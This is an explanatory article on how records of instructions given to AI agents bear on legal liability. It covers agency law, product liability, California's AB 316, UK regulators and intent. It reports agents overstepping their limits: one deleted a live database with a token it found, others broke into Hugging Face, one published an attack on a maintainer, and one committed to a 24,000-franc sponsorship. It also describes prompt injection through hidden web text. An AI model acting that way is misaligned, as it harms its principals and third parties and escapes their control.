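# Records of the instructions given to AI agents, and how they show who caused a harm

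## What an instruction record is and what it is for

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as email, payments or code. An instruction record stores every instruction the agent received, with its author, time and wording, and links it to the actions that followed. People mostly need the record after something has gone wrong. When an agent has deleted a database or signed a ruinous contract, a court, a regulator or the owner of the business will want to know whether somebody told the agent to do it, and a signed contract does not show that.

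An AI agent can take actions itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies to a message and leaves a person to decide what to do with the reply. The software around the agent's model passes it a text that contains the task and a list of tools. The model writes back either a message or a request to use a tool, for instance to pay an invoice. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model. This loop can run for hundreds of rounds on one instruction from a person, who usually sees very few of those rounds.

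Some of those rounds already involve people's money. In October 2026 large US banks were blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts, including tools whose users had handed over their own login details, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026). The banks were also exploring forms of controlled access.

### The parties

The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The developer builds the model or the agent software. The deployer configures the agent and puts it to use, and the user types the request. One party often fills several of these roles. For example, a shop owner who installs a purchasing agent and gives it errands is its deployer, user and principal. Outsiders have no right to instruct the agent, but it reads their emails and web pages.

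The vocabulary is confusing because the law and the AI companies use the same words differently. In agency law, which covers people who act for others, an "agent" is a person, and the "principal" is whoever that person can legally bind. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principals" for Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's documents use "developer" for a customer who builds on OpenAI's models, whom others would often call the deployer.

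Even in its plain sense, "developer" can mean several parties. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that a model maker, an application company, a systems integrator and the business customer may each do some of the development and control a different part of the chain that leads to the harmful act.

### The layers of text that steer an agent

The developer's layer is the deepest and the hardest to record. A developer trains a model on many examples until it tends to behave in certain ways. Those tendencies are stored in the model's numerical parameters, so nobody can read them as sentences. A record can include the model's name and version, but not the wording of its training.

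Developers publish how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains root-level rules and defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher level when two conflict. A hard rule applies when a user asks for help with a bomb, but the model will generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse is only a low-ranking default.

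The deployer adds standing instructions that apply to every task, such as a system prompt, a configuration file or saved memory. These can change the agent's behaviour a good deal. An article in Lawfare recalls that in the early days of Microsoft's Bing Chat, system-level instructions stressing secrecy and brand protection made the chatbot defensive when users challenged it. The deployer also supplies things other than text, such as passwords, connections to other systems and spending limits. A password may let the agent do something its instructions don't permit, and months can pass before anyone notices.

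Then comes the user's request, which is often the shortest text of the lot and the vaguest.

While it works, the agent also takes in retrieved material, such as emails, web pages, attachments and tool outputs. This material is supposed to inform the agent, not direct it. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat any instructions inside quoted text, file attachments or tool outputs as information. However, the model receives retrieved material in the same stream of text as its real instructions. Labels mark who each part came from, but the model respects them only because of its training, which is imperfect.

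Outsiders can exploit that weakness by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. A web page might include an instruction for any AI agent to forward its user's inbox to a stranger, written in white on a white background so that human visitors don't see it. The attempt fails if the agent just reports the line as odd, but if the agent forwards the inbox, the stranger has in effect given it an instruction.

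Finally, agents send messages to one another. A coordinating agent may split a job and send part of it to a second agent, which starts work from a paragraph of text. That paragraph may repeat the principal's wishes accurately or garble them. It may also contain something the coordinating agent read on a web page an hour earlier.

When layers of instructions conflict, the AI developer's ranking is meant to decide which instruction prevails. For the revised Model Spec, the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones and, if that doesn't resolve the conflict, later instructions override earlier ones. Where an instruction appeared can therefore matter as much as its wording.

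### Four sources of a harm

A harmful act by an agent can come from an instruction, meaning that someone with the right to direct the agent told it to do the act or something that plainly included the act.

A harm can come from design, when the training, the defaults, the choice of tools or the lack of a confirmation step produces it regardless of what the user typed. Design here includes the deployer's configuration as well as the developer's product. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, divides responsibility between developer and deployer by what each controls. The developer is responsible for the product it shipped, including its defects and declared limits. The deployer is responsible for the tasks it set, the credentials it handed over, and who approved that scope and monitored the agent.

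It can come from outside interference, of which prompt injection is the typical form.

The act can also be the agent's own choice, meaning a step that no instruction called for and no design decision specifically produced. "Choice" here means only that the other explanations have failed, and it does not imply that the agent has a will. This category is the easiest to dispute, because everything a model does comes from its training in some way and could therefore be called design. The definition says "specifically" because training a model to be persistent is not the same as deciding that it should sign a particular contract on a particular day. Whether the developer should still be held responsible for the contract is a legal question that the label does not settle.

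These sources often combine. Brinsa describes a user who asks an agent for help with a customer's complaint and wants a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send emails without asking. If private data leaks, no single prompt explains the leak.

### The trade-fair example

In an invented case, a shop owner tells a purchasing agent to get the shop into a trade fair, "whatever it takes". The agent signs a sponsorship contract for 24,000 euros. A standing instruction caps payments at 5,000 euros, but the payment tool does not enforce the cap. The agent has also read an email from the fair's organiser with text urging it to accept the sponsorship.

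Suppose that only the signed contract and the bank statement survive. They are fully consistent with an owner who told the agent to get a place at the fair at any price, got one through the sponsorship, and later regretted it.

They fit a design fault too. Somebody wrote the limit down as a sentence and nobody built it into the tool that moves the money. Something very like this happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. By Brinsa's account, a coding agent there ran into a problem with a credential while working in a test environment. In an unrelated file it found an access token for the company's cloud provider, and it used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database. The backups went too. All this took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token allowed the deletion and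 the cloud platform asked for no confirmation. (No one had asked for the deletion either, so the case is not purely one of design.)

The same two documents are equally consistent with the agent having chosen the sponsorship itself. If the organiser also rented out plain stands for less than 5,000 euros and the agent had the price list, nothing in the owner's request made the sponsorship necessary, and the missing check on payments only allowed it. The agent itself would have turned "get us in" into "sponsor the event".

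Outside interference is also possible, and even the email would not show whether it happened, because the wording could be the same either way. The email was ordinary marketing if the agent weighed it as a sales pitch, as a human buyer would, but it was a prompt injection if the agent obeyed it as an order. In that case, the organiser who profited from it owes an explanation.

An instruction record would narrow this down because, unlike the contract and the bank statement, it would show that the cap existed, who wrote it and when, whether the owner's request came before or after it, and what the agent had read by the time it signed. It would also show where the cap appeared, which matters under a ranking like OpenAI's. A cap in a deployer's system prompt would outrank the owner's request. If the owner had written both at the same level, an explicit figure should probably still override a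 permission only implied by "whatever it takes". But if the cap was in a document that the agent happened to open, the model might have been right to treat it as information rather than an instruction.

### Ferguson's claim about audit trails

The most prominent official statement on what such records contain came from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator for consumer protection and competition. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson objected to what Brinsa quotes as "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and declined to describe agents as actors that "break loose". Ferguson argued that when a person directs a tool and it does as directed, nobody treats the tool as the problem. According to both Hennis and Brinsa, Ferguson also claimed that AI companies had said their systems slipped out of human control, and that the audit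 trails later showed the systems carrying out the instructions they had received.

The remarks have no legal force. Hennis and Brinsa both stress that they were comments at a conference, with no rule or court decision behind them. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan nonetheless concludes from Ferguson's phrase "audit trails tell the real story" that companies will need unalterable logs showing, for each instruction, who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits were in force. On this view, companies without such logs would not survive scrutiny under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. This is a prediction about enforcement, but it has some basis, since the same article notes reports that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator METR.

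Commentators disagree about whom Ferguson meant. Hennis writes that Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presents the remarks as directed at businesses that use agents. Hennis interprets the remarks as placing responsibility on whoever gave the instruction, whatever that person's job title.

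Ferguson's past positions fit Hennis's reading better than a general transfer of blame to developers. In September 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. By Brinsa's summary of the dissent, a provider is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use its product to break the law, not merely because someone could use it to deceive. This leaves much unsettled in the trade-fair case, because the instructions "whatever it takes" and the 5,000 euro cap conflict.

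The opposing view is that in some incidents no person asked for the harmful act. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, writes that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading AI company directed, requested or even suggested the break-ins that their agents carried out. OpenAI described its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, as an unintended by-product of the models trying to solve a security test.

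The two sides may disagree more about the word "told" than about the facts. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says of that same intrusion in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the agent did what someone had asked of it, but by cheating. Woodward is talking about the goal, while Johnson is talking about the steps. In the trade-fair case, the owner told the agent to get the shop into the fair, but nobody told it to spend 24,000 euros, and a standing spending cap prohibited it. The sponsorship looks like obedience if the log contains only the owner's request, but if the log also includes the cap, it is much harder to say that the agent simply did what it was told.

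## When the law treats an agent's act as the principal's or the developer's

Courts often have to decide when one person is legally responsible for what another did, so lawyers were arguing over what counts as being "told" to do something long before AI agents existed. American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which condenses many court decisions into numbered rules. The American Law Institute, which published it, is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The Restatement is therefore not a statute, but judges often follow it.

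The rules cover two kinds of dispute, which depend on different facts. An outsider may want to hold the principal to a contract the agent made, or may want compensation for an injury the agent caused (a tort).

### The rules for human agents

Under the Restatement, an agency relationship arises only when one person (the principal) shows that another (the agent) is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Neither has to sign anything or use the word "agent".

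A human agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. The authority is express if the principal stated the act specifically, and implied if the act is necessary or incidental to what the principal asked for. For example, an assistant whose employer says "rent us a stand" has express authority to rent one and implied authority to pay the usual deposit.

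The word "reasonably" limits how literally an agent may take an instruction. If the agent knows what the principal meant by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the phrase, given everything the agent had notice of. In the trade-fair example, a human assistant who had read the 5,000 euro cap could hardly believe that "whatever it takes" allowed spending 24,000, unless something suggested that the owner had lifted the cap. An assistant who had never seen the cap would have a better case. A record therefore has to show that the limit reached the agent before the agent acted, not just that it existed somewhere in the business.

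An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. If a shop gives an employee the title of purchasing manager, a supplier can usually hold the shop to the manager's orders, even ones the owner had privately forbidden. The agent's own assurances aren't enough. The fair's organiser never saw the owner's cap, so the cap alone would not release the owner. A court would consider what the organiser had seen from the owner, such as an email address at the shop's domain, earlier bookings that the owner had honoured, or a notice that large purchases needed approval.

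A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then counts as if the principal had authorised it from the start. Conduct can be enough, so an owner who reads the sponsorship contract and later sets up in the sponsors' hall has probably ratified it. Ratification requires knowledge of the important facts, so an owner who never opened the confirmation email usually has not ratified the contract. The principal must also accept the whole deal or none of it. To show whether a principal ratified a contract, a record has to include what the principal learned and did after it was signed.

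Different rules apply to injuries. An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment, meaning while doing assigned work or otherwise acting under the employer's control. An act can be within that scope even if it breaks the employer's orders, so an employer may well have to pay for a crash caused by a van driver who had been told not to speed. The employer's liability ends when the employee starts an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all. Older cases distinguish a detour, such as driving three streets out of the way for coffee, from a frolic, such as taking the van to another city for the weekend. The employer is still liable for the driving during a detour, but only the driver is liable during a frolic.

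These rules apply to employees, whose employer has the right to control how they do the work. A client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's torts, but can still be liable for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe two such claims and extend them to AI agents. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control it. When an AI agent picks other AI agents for parts of a job, they expect courts to treat a bad pick as the human principal's failure to supervise.

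### Why software is not an agent in law

The Restatement's definition of agency requires two persons, and its official comments expressly exclude computer programs. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. Gabison and Xian add that an agency relationship requires the agent's agreement, which current AI agents cannot genuinely give. They also point out that a model may act differently when someone merely rewords a request.

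Instability seems the weaker of these reasons, because human agents are erratic too. A more practical obstacle is that nobody can collect money from an AI agent, because it owns nothing. A human agent who exceeds his authority may owe the third party damages, and an employee who crashes while driving on a personal errand has to pay for the damage. When agency law releases the principal of an AI agent, however, the loss has to fall on the developer, the deployer or the victim.

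Treating an AI agent as a mere instrument, like a fax machine, is harsher on users than it sounds, because the agent's messages count as the user's own and the user cannot argue that it exceeded its authority. American contract law goes some way in this direction. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no person reviewed their actions. The Act is much less help when the program did something its user had forbidden.

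This is one reason scholars keep borrowing from agency law. Its rules give weight to the limits a principal set, while protecting outsiders who relied on what the principal showed them. Other writers borrow its duties instead. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, Sally Hubbard starts from the duties that lawyers and estate agents owe their clients and asks whether AI agents will serve users or the corporations that deploy them. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, especially in fields such as finance and health care. Neither proposal requires treating software as a person, because the duties would fall on companies.

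### Product liability and the developer

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, or anyone else in the chain that supplied it. American law recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a cracked brake disc. This kind matters little for software because the copies are identical, so the arguments about AI agents will mostly be about design and warnings.

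Courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, as the American Law Institute formulated it in 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

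The risk-utility test can be put as a comparison. Let *B* be the extra cost of the safer design per task, including any usefulness it sacrifices, *L* the loss when things go wrong, and *p₀* and *p₁* the chances of that loss under the actual and the safer design. The safer design is worth adopting when

*B* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one purchasing task in 10,000 ends in an unwanted contract that costs the user 20,000 euros, and that a confirmation screen before signing would prevent nine in ten of these. The screen would save an average of 1.80 euros per task. If it appears only before contracts, it takes a few seconds now and then, and leaving it out looks like a defect. If it appears before every step, the time users lose may be worth more than the money saved, and they will start clicking through without reading. Courts rarely have figures this clean,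 but to make the comparison they need the developer's records to show how often the failure occurred and which safer designs were available when the product shipped.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a plaintiff doesn't have to propose an alternative design, which helps those who know little about software. The test works only where ordinary people have definite expectations. Most would expect a purchasing agent to respect a written spending limit, but few have a settled idea of how it should treat a sentence in an email attachment. California lets plaintiffs use either test, though its courts reserve consumer expectations for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Once a California plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

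A product can also be defective because the maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced. Only a warning that reached the user counts, so a sentence deep in the terms of service is weaker evidence that the user was warned than a notice on the screen where the owner switched on automatic payments. A warning usually does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out.

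One obstacle to a product liability claim is that an AI agent may not count as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles this question by expressly including software. Gabison and Xian argue that software has features of both a product and a service, and that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. For services, American courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care.

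The other obstacle is that American courts generally reserve strict product liability for injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and an unwanted sponsorship is a purely financial loss. The shop owner would probably have to sue the developer for breach of contract or for a misleading description of the product, and the developer's terms of service may well limit both claims.

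### What AB 316 and the UK regulators rule out

A company whose agent has caused harm may not escape liability by blaming the agent. Air Canada tried a similar defence in 2024, when it argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its own website. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This wording is broad enough to cover both a developer and a shop owner who uses AI. Assembly Bill 316 created the section, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell tied her bill to cases in which AI had led children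 to self-harm or suicide.

The ban is narrow in other respects. Defendants keep every other affirmative defence and may still present evidence about causation or foreseeability. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also present evidence of the comparative fault of other people or companies. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The law also does not make anyone liable by itself, so a plaintiff still has to prove carelessness, a defect or some other ground for the claim.

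Under AB 316, therefore, a developer cannot argue that "the agent did it on its own" but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen such an act. Much of the evidence for the first argument would also support the second. Whether the second argument succeeds depends partly on how generally a court describes the act. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would buy this sponsorship from this organiser, but it is easy to predict that an agent with a payment tool might overspend.

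AB 316 does not bar a defendant from arguing that an outsider caused the harm through prompt injection. But the defendant would need to produce the planted text and show that the agent had read it before acting.

British regulators have reached a similar position without a new statute. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. A November letter to ministers, DRCF (2026), sets out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market. According to the law firm Ashurst, the forum had already said in a March 2026 paper that autonomy does not reduce legal accountability. The forum also warned in that paper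 that responsibility becomes hard to locate when it is split among "many hands".

The competition regulator's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026) says that a business dealing with consumers is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaches can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A log showing that the agent misled a customer on its own initiative would not remove that responsibility. The log could still show whether the business had tested the agent, reviewed its conversations and fixed problems quickly, all of which the CMA expects. The guidance concerns consumer law, so it does not decide whether the shop owner has to honour a contract with a trade-fair organiser.

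### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Neither AB 316 nor the British guidance explains how to divide responsibility among several parties in court. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a method for American tort law, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what it takes for people to act together. On that account, they must intend the joint activity, have individual plans that fit together, respond to each other and stay committed, and all of them must know this. Yao argues that AI agents imitate some of these conditions, without claiming that they meet them. The agents adjust to feedback and break a goal into steps, so users behave as though they and the agent shared a plan. Harm tends to arise where the user and the agent did not in fact share one.

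In *pure tool use*, a person controls every step, as with a calculator or a text editor. Ordinary product law applies.

In *joint planning*, a person often sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, so that liability for the agent's choice of means falls mainly on the developer or deployer that left it unconstrained. In other cases the AI recommends something and a person carries it out. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would assign responsibility there according to what the screen showed. The developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the screen presented invented cases as retrieved ones, but most of the fault is the lawyers' if they filed cases that were labelled as unverified.

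*Autonomous drift* means the agent has replaced the user's goal with another. Yao's example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, although the user never asked for anything like this. Yao treats this as a frolic, so the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design with no check to catch the drift.

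To decide which category applies, a court would look at the harmful step by itself and put four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation? Such a step is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or lies outside the user's ordinary environment.

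If a chain leads from the goal to the step but the step was unauthorised, the case is joint planning. If there is no such chain, it is drift. A dangerous step creates a duty to ask first, but the danger doesn't change the classification.

Different parts of one incident can fall into different categories. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution to a project. The agent's operator had let it find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work with minimal prompting, and had not reviewed the post. Yao classes the original delegation as joint planning and the writing of the attack as closer to drift. The publication raises the design question again, because the agent took a legally risky step that nobody had confirmed.

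All of this depends on the log, by which Yao means a complete, timestamped trace of user inputs, agent outputs, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and changes in the system's state. Yao prefers the log to the user's state of mind, because vague instructions prove little about what the user was thinking, and to the neural network's inner workings, because courts cannot yet rely on research into them.

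The method is useful mainly because it replaces a vague question about blame with several that people can check. One weakness is that its second question relies on subgoals the agent itself declared, and a model can write a plausible link between almost any goal and almost any act. Suppose one agent writes "sponsors get meetings, so become a sponsor" before signing a sponsorship contract, and another signs the same contract without explanation. Only the first has recorded a link between the act and its goal, so the second may look like drift even though both did the same thing. A court would do better to ask whether the step could sensibly have served the goal, and to treat the agent's explanation as one piece of evidence.

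The comparison with an independent contractor is also open to dispute. It seems to reward vague instructions, since a user who specifies less has less control and so is liable for less. Gabison and Xian instead assume, for their analysis, that the principal has enough control to be liable as an employer is. The CMA's guidance also compares the agent to an employee.

The disagreement is about what counts as control. Yao looks at whether the user actually directed the steps. Under the Restatement, the right to direct the steps is enough to make the person carrying them out an employee. A user can normally stop an agent, reduce its permissions or require approval for each payment, so under that test the employee is often the closer analogy. Yao's position moves closer to the Restatement's by assigning a share of the fault to users who knowingly grant broad autonomy, but the choice of initial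 test still matters when there is little evidence.

The frolic doctrine is also hard to apply to a program, because the Restatement's test is whether the employee meant to serve the employer, and a program has no such purpose for a court to find. Yao substitutes the chain of subgoals for purpose. This is sensible, but it is a new rule modelled on the old one. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against real court decisions.

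### The Davos sponsorship

The framework's main test case is Yao's retelling of a New York Times report from March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

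Yao classifies the sponsorship as joint planning rather than drift if the log shows that the agent chose it to get Heyneman into Davos, because it served his goal even though it was unauthorised. Yao thinks a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the agent could negotiate and accept payment terms without a spending cap, a limit on its authority or a confirmation step. Heyneman would bear part of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket power to sign contracts or make payments.

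This deals with responsibility for the damage, but the organisers wanted to enforce a deal. Calling the agent an independent contractor doesn't settle whether the deal is binding, because human contractors can also bind their clients, as a lawyer in private practice does when settling a case with the client's permission. The organisers' claim would depend on the rules of authority, if a court were willing to apply them to software (and if American principles governed a Swiss deal, which is far from certain).

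Actual authority looks doubtful on the reported facts, because a meeting does not require a corporate sponsorship, so the purchase was hardly incidental to the request. Apparent authority is harder to judge. If the messages came from Heyneman's own account and read as though he had written them, the businessman had some reason to believe the deal was authorized. If they disclosed that an AI agent was writing on Heyneman's behalf, a careful businessman might have checked before relying on a commitment of that size. The agent's own statement that it had authority would not count unless the court treated the agent as a mere instrument, which would make its statements Heyneman's.

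His payment doesn't look like ratification, since he had refused the sponsorship and paid a much smaller sum to attend. The case for ratification would be stronger if he had accepted a sponsor's privileges while knowing the price.

In the trade-fair example, the written cap helps the shop owner argue that the agent lacked actual authority. It doesn't help the owner dispute apparent authority, because the organiser could not see it. The organiser's email might, since a party that planted an instruction to make the agent accept can hardly claim it reasonably believed that the owner had freely decided to accept.

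### Whether strict liability would make the sorting unnecessary

Some scholars would avoid most of this by making the developer liable whatever the cause. Yao cites David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate the harm done by highly autonomous machines. The economic argument, set out by Gabison and Xian, is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, and users often cannot spot a defect in an AI agent, let alone repair it. Strict liability would also appeal to injured bystanders, who have no access to the logs and should not have to pay for an inquiry into which company wrote which line of a system prompt.

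Yao accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when there is no evidence about the interaction. But if the developer or deployer controlled the logging, Yao would count the missing evidence against that party.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, but still has to show that there was a defect and that it caused the harm. Gabison and Xian point out that the risk-utility test brings back much of the inquiry into reasonable care. Strict liability also has no bearing on whether Heyneman owed the organisers 24,000 francs.

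Even when strict liability works as intended, who caused the harm matters again once the victim has been paid. Suppose an agent does 90,000 euros of damage to a bystander's property, and the law makes every responsible party liable for the whole sum. The bystander collects it from the developer, who has the most money. The developer then sues the others for contribution, meaning their shares of what it paid. The court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the developer, 50% to the deployer for switching off a confirmation step, and 30% to an outsider who planted an instruction. The developer can then recover 45,000 euros from the deployer and 27,000 from the outsider, and bears the remaining 18,000 itself. Without a record of who switched off the confirmation step and where the planted instruction came from, the court would have to guess at those percentages.

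Companies can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance who will pay. Gabison and Xian, following the economist Ronald Coase, think contracts are the best way to allocate the risk once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default. If the deployer has promised to cover all the developer's losses, the percentages no longer matter between them. But such promises often exclude losses that the other side caused, so the companies still have to establish the cause. These contracts also don't bind the outsider who planted the text.

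So strict liability would probably get victims paid sooner, and it would keep them out of the dispute over what caused the harm. The companies would still need the record to argue that dispute among themselves.

### Facts that each legal question requires

| Legal question | Facts the record must hold |
|---|---|
| Did the principal give actual authority? | Exact wording, author and time of each request and standing instruction; which limits had reached the agent before it acted |
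| Was there apparent authority? | What the principal had shown the third party, including accounts, earlier dealings and notices; every message the agent sent; whether it disclosed that it was software |
| Did the principal ratify the act? | When the principal learned of the act, which terms the principal saw, and what the principal did next |
| Who controlled the means, and did the act stay within the task? | The overall goal; the chain of subgoals and tool calls; permissions; each approval, refusal or interruption by a person |
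| Did the principal select or supervise the agent carelessly? | Checks made before deployment; alerts, reviews and complaints; how quickly someone responded |
| Was the design defective? | Model and software versions; default settings; limits that the software enforced; confirmation steps; safer designs available at the time |
| Did the developer fail to warn? | The warning as it appeared on screen, when it appeared, and how the user responded |
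| Was the harm foreseeable? | Test results and earlier incidents known to the developer or deployer, with dates |
| How should the parties share the loss? | Who set or removed each safeguard; the origin of any outside text the agent read before the harmful step; contract terms on who pays |

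## What an instruction proves about intent

Crimes, and some civil claims such as fraud, depend partly on what a person had in mind. A court cannot observe a person's state of mind, so it infers it from their words and conduct. An instruction is often the closest thing to a direct statement of what its author wanted, but how much it proves depends on its wording and on which mental state the law requires.

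### The mental states

American lawyers usually take their definitions of intent from the *Model Penal Code* (1962), a model criminal statute by the American Law Institute that many states have drawn on.

A person acts with purpose when they are trying to bring about the result. The best evidence of purpose in a record is an instruction that names the act, or a rule that makes sense only if the act was the aim. In the trade-fair example, "take the sponsorship even though it's over the limit" would show that the owner's purpose was to buy the sponsorship, while "whatever it takes" shows only a purpose to get into the fair.

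Knowledge requires less than purpose, because a person who is practically certain that a result will follow acts knowingly even without wanting it. The evidence for knowledge is mostly about what information reached the person, and when. If the agent told the owner in a message that it was about to sign for 24,000 euros, and the owner opened the message and let the agent carry on, the owner knew. An unread message proves very little about what the owner knew.

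Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The typical evidence is that someone received a warning and changed nothing. If an owner had watched the agent break the spending cap twice the month before and still left the payment tool connected, the owner would have trouble denying recklessness.

A negligent person didn't notice the risk but should have. A court judges negligence by comparing the person's conduct with that of a reasonable person, so it isn't strictly a state of mind. Under the Code, negligence is criminal only if it is a gross departure from that standard, but an ordinary lapse can be enough for a civil claim. The evidence of negligence in a record is mainly what is missing, such as a test of whether the payment tool enforced the cap.

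Courts also treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge, so that people can't avoid liability by refusing to look. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. "Get it done and don't tell me how" is about as close as an instruction comes to meeting both requirements. Switching off an agent's alerts could count too, but people also do that because there are too many, so the timing matters. Switching them off the morning after a worrying alert looks much worse than doing so in the first week.

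### United States v. Coscia

The commodities trader Michael Coscia received a three-year sentence partly because of what he had asked a programmer to build. In 2015 a jury convicted him of fraud and of spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in an opinion by Judge Kenneth Ripple.

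One round of trading in copper shows how the scheme worked. Coscia offered five contracts at a price of 32755, slightly above the market. His software then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Other traders saw heavy demand, the price rose, and somebody bought his five contracts. He then did the reverse, placing a small order to buy at 32750 and orders to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices, which pushed the price down. Once he had bought his five contracts, the software cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made 1.4 million dollars.

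Coscia's defence was plausible. The orders were real, and anyone quick enough could have traded against them. He argued that high-frequency traders cancel about 98% of their orders and that cancelling is legal. To other traders, an order that someone will cancel if the market moves looks the same as one that person never wanted anyone to accept. The prosecutors therefore had to prove that when Coscia placed the large orders, he already intended to cancel them.

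Some of their evidence was statistical. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, against 65% of the large orders from other high-frequency traders. The design of the software was stronger evidence of intent. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or once the small order had traded, or once part of a large order had been filled. Someone who wanted the large orders to trade would probably not cancel them because they had begun to fill.

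Jeremiah Park, who designed the two programs, testified that Coscia had asked for them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. When investigators asked Coscia why the software protected only the large orders from being filled, he answered that it was just how someone had programmed it, which was a weak answer because he had commissioned the software himself.

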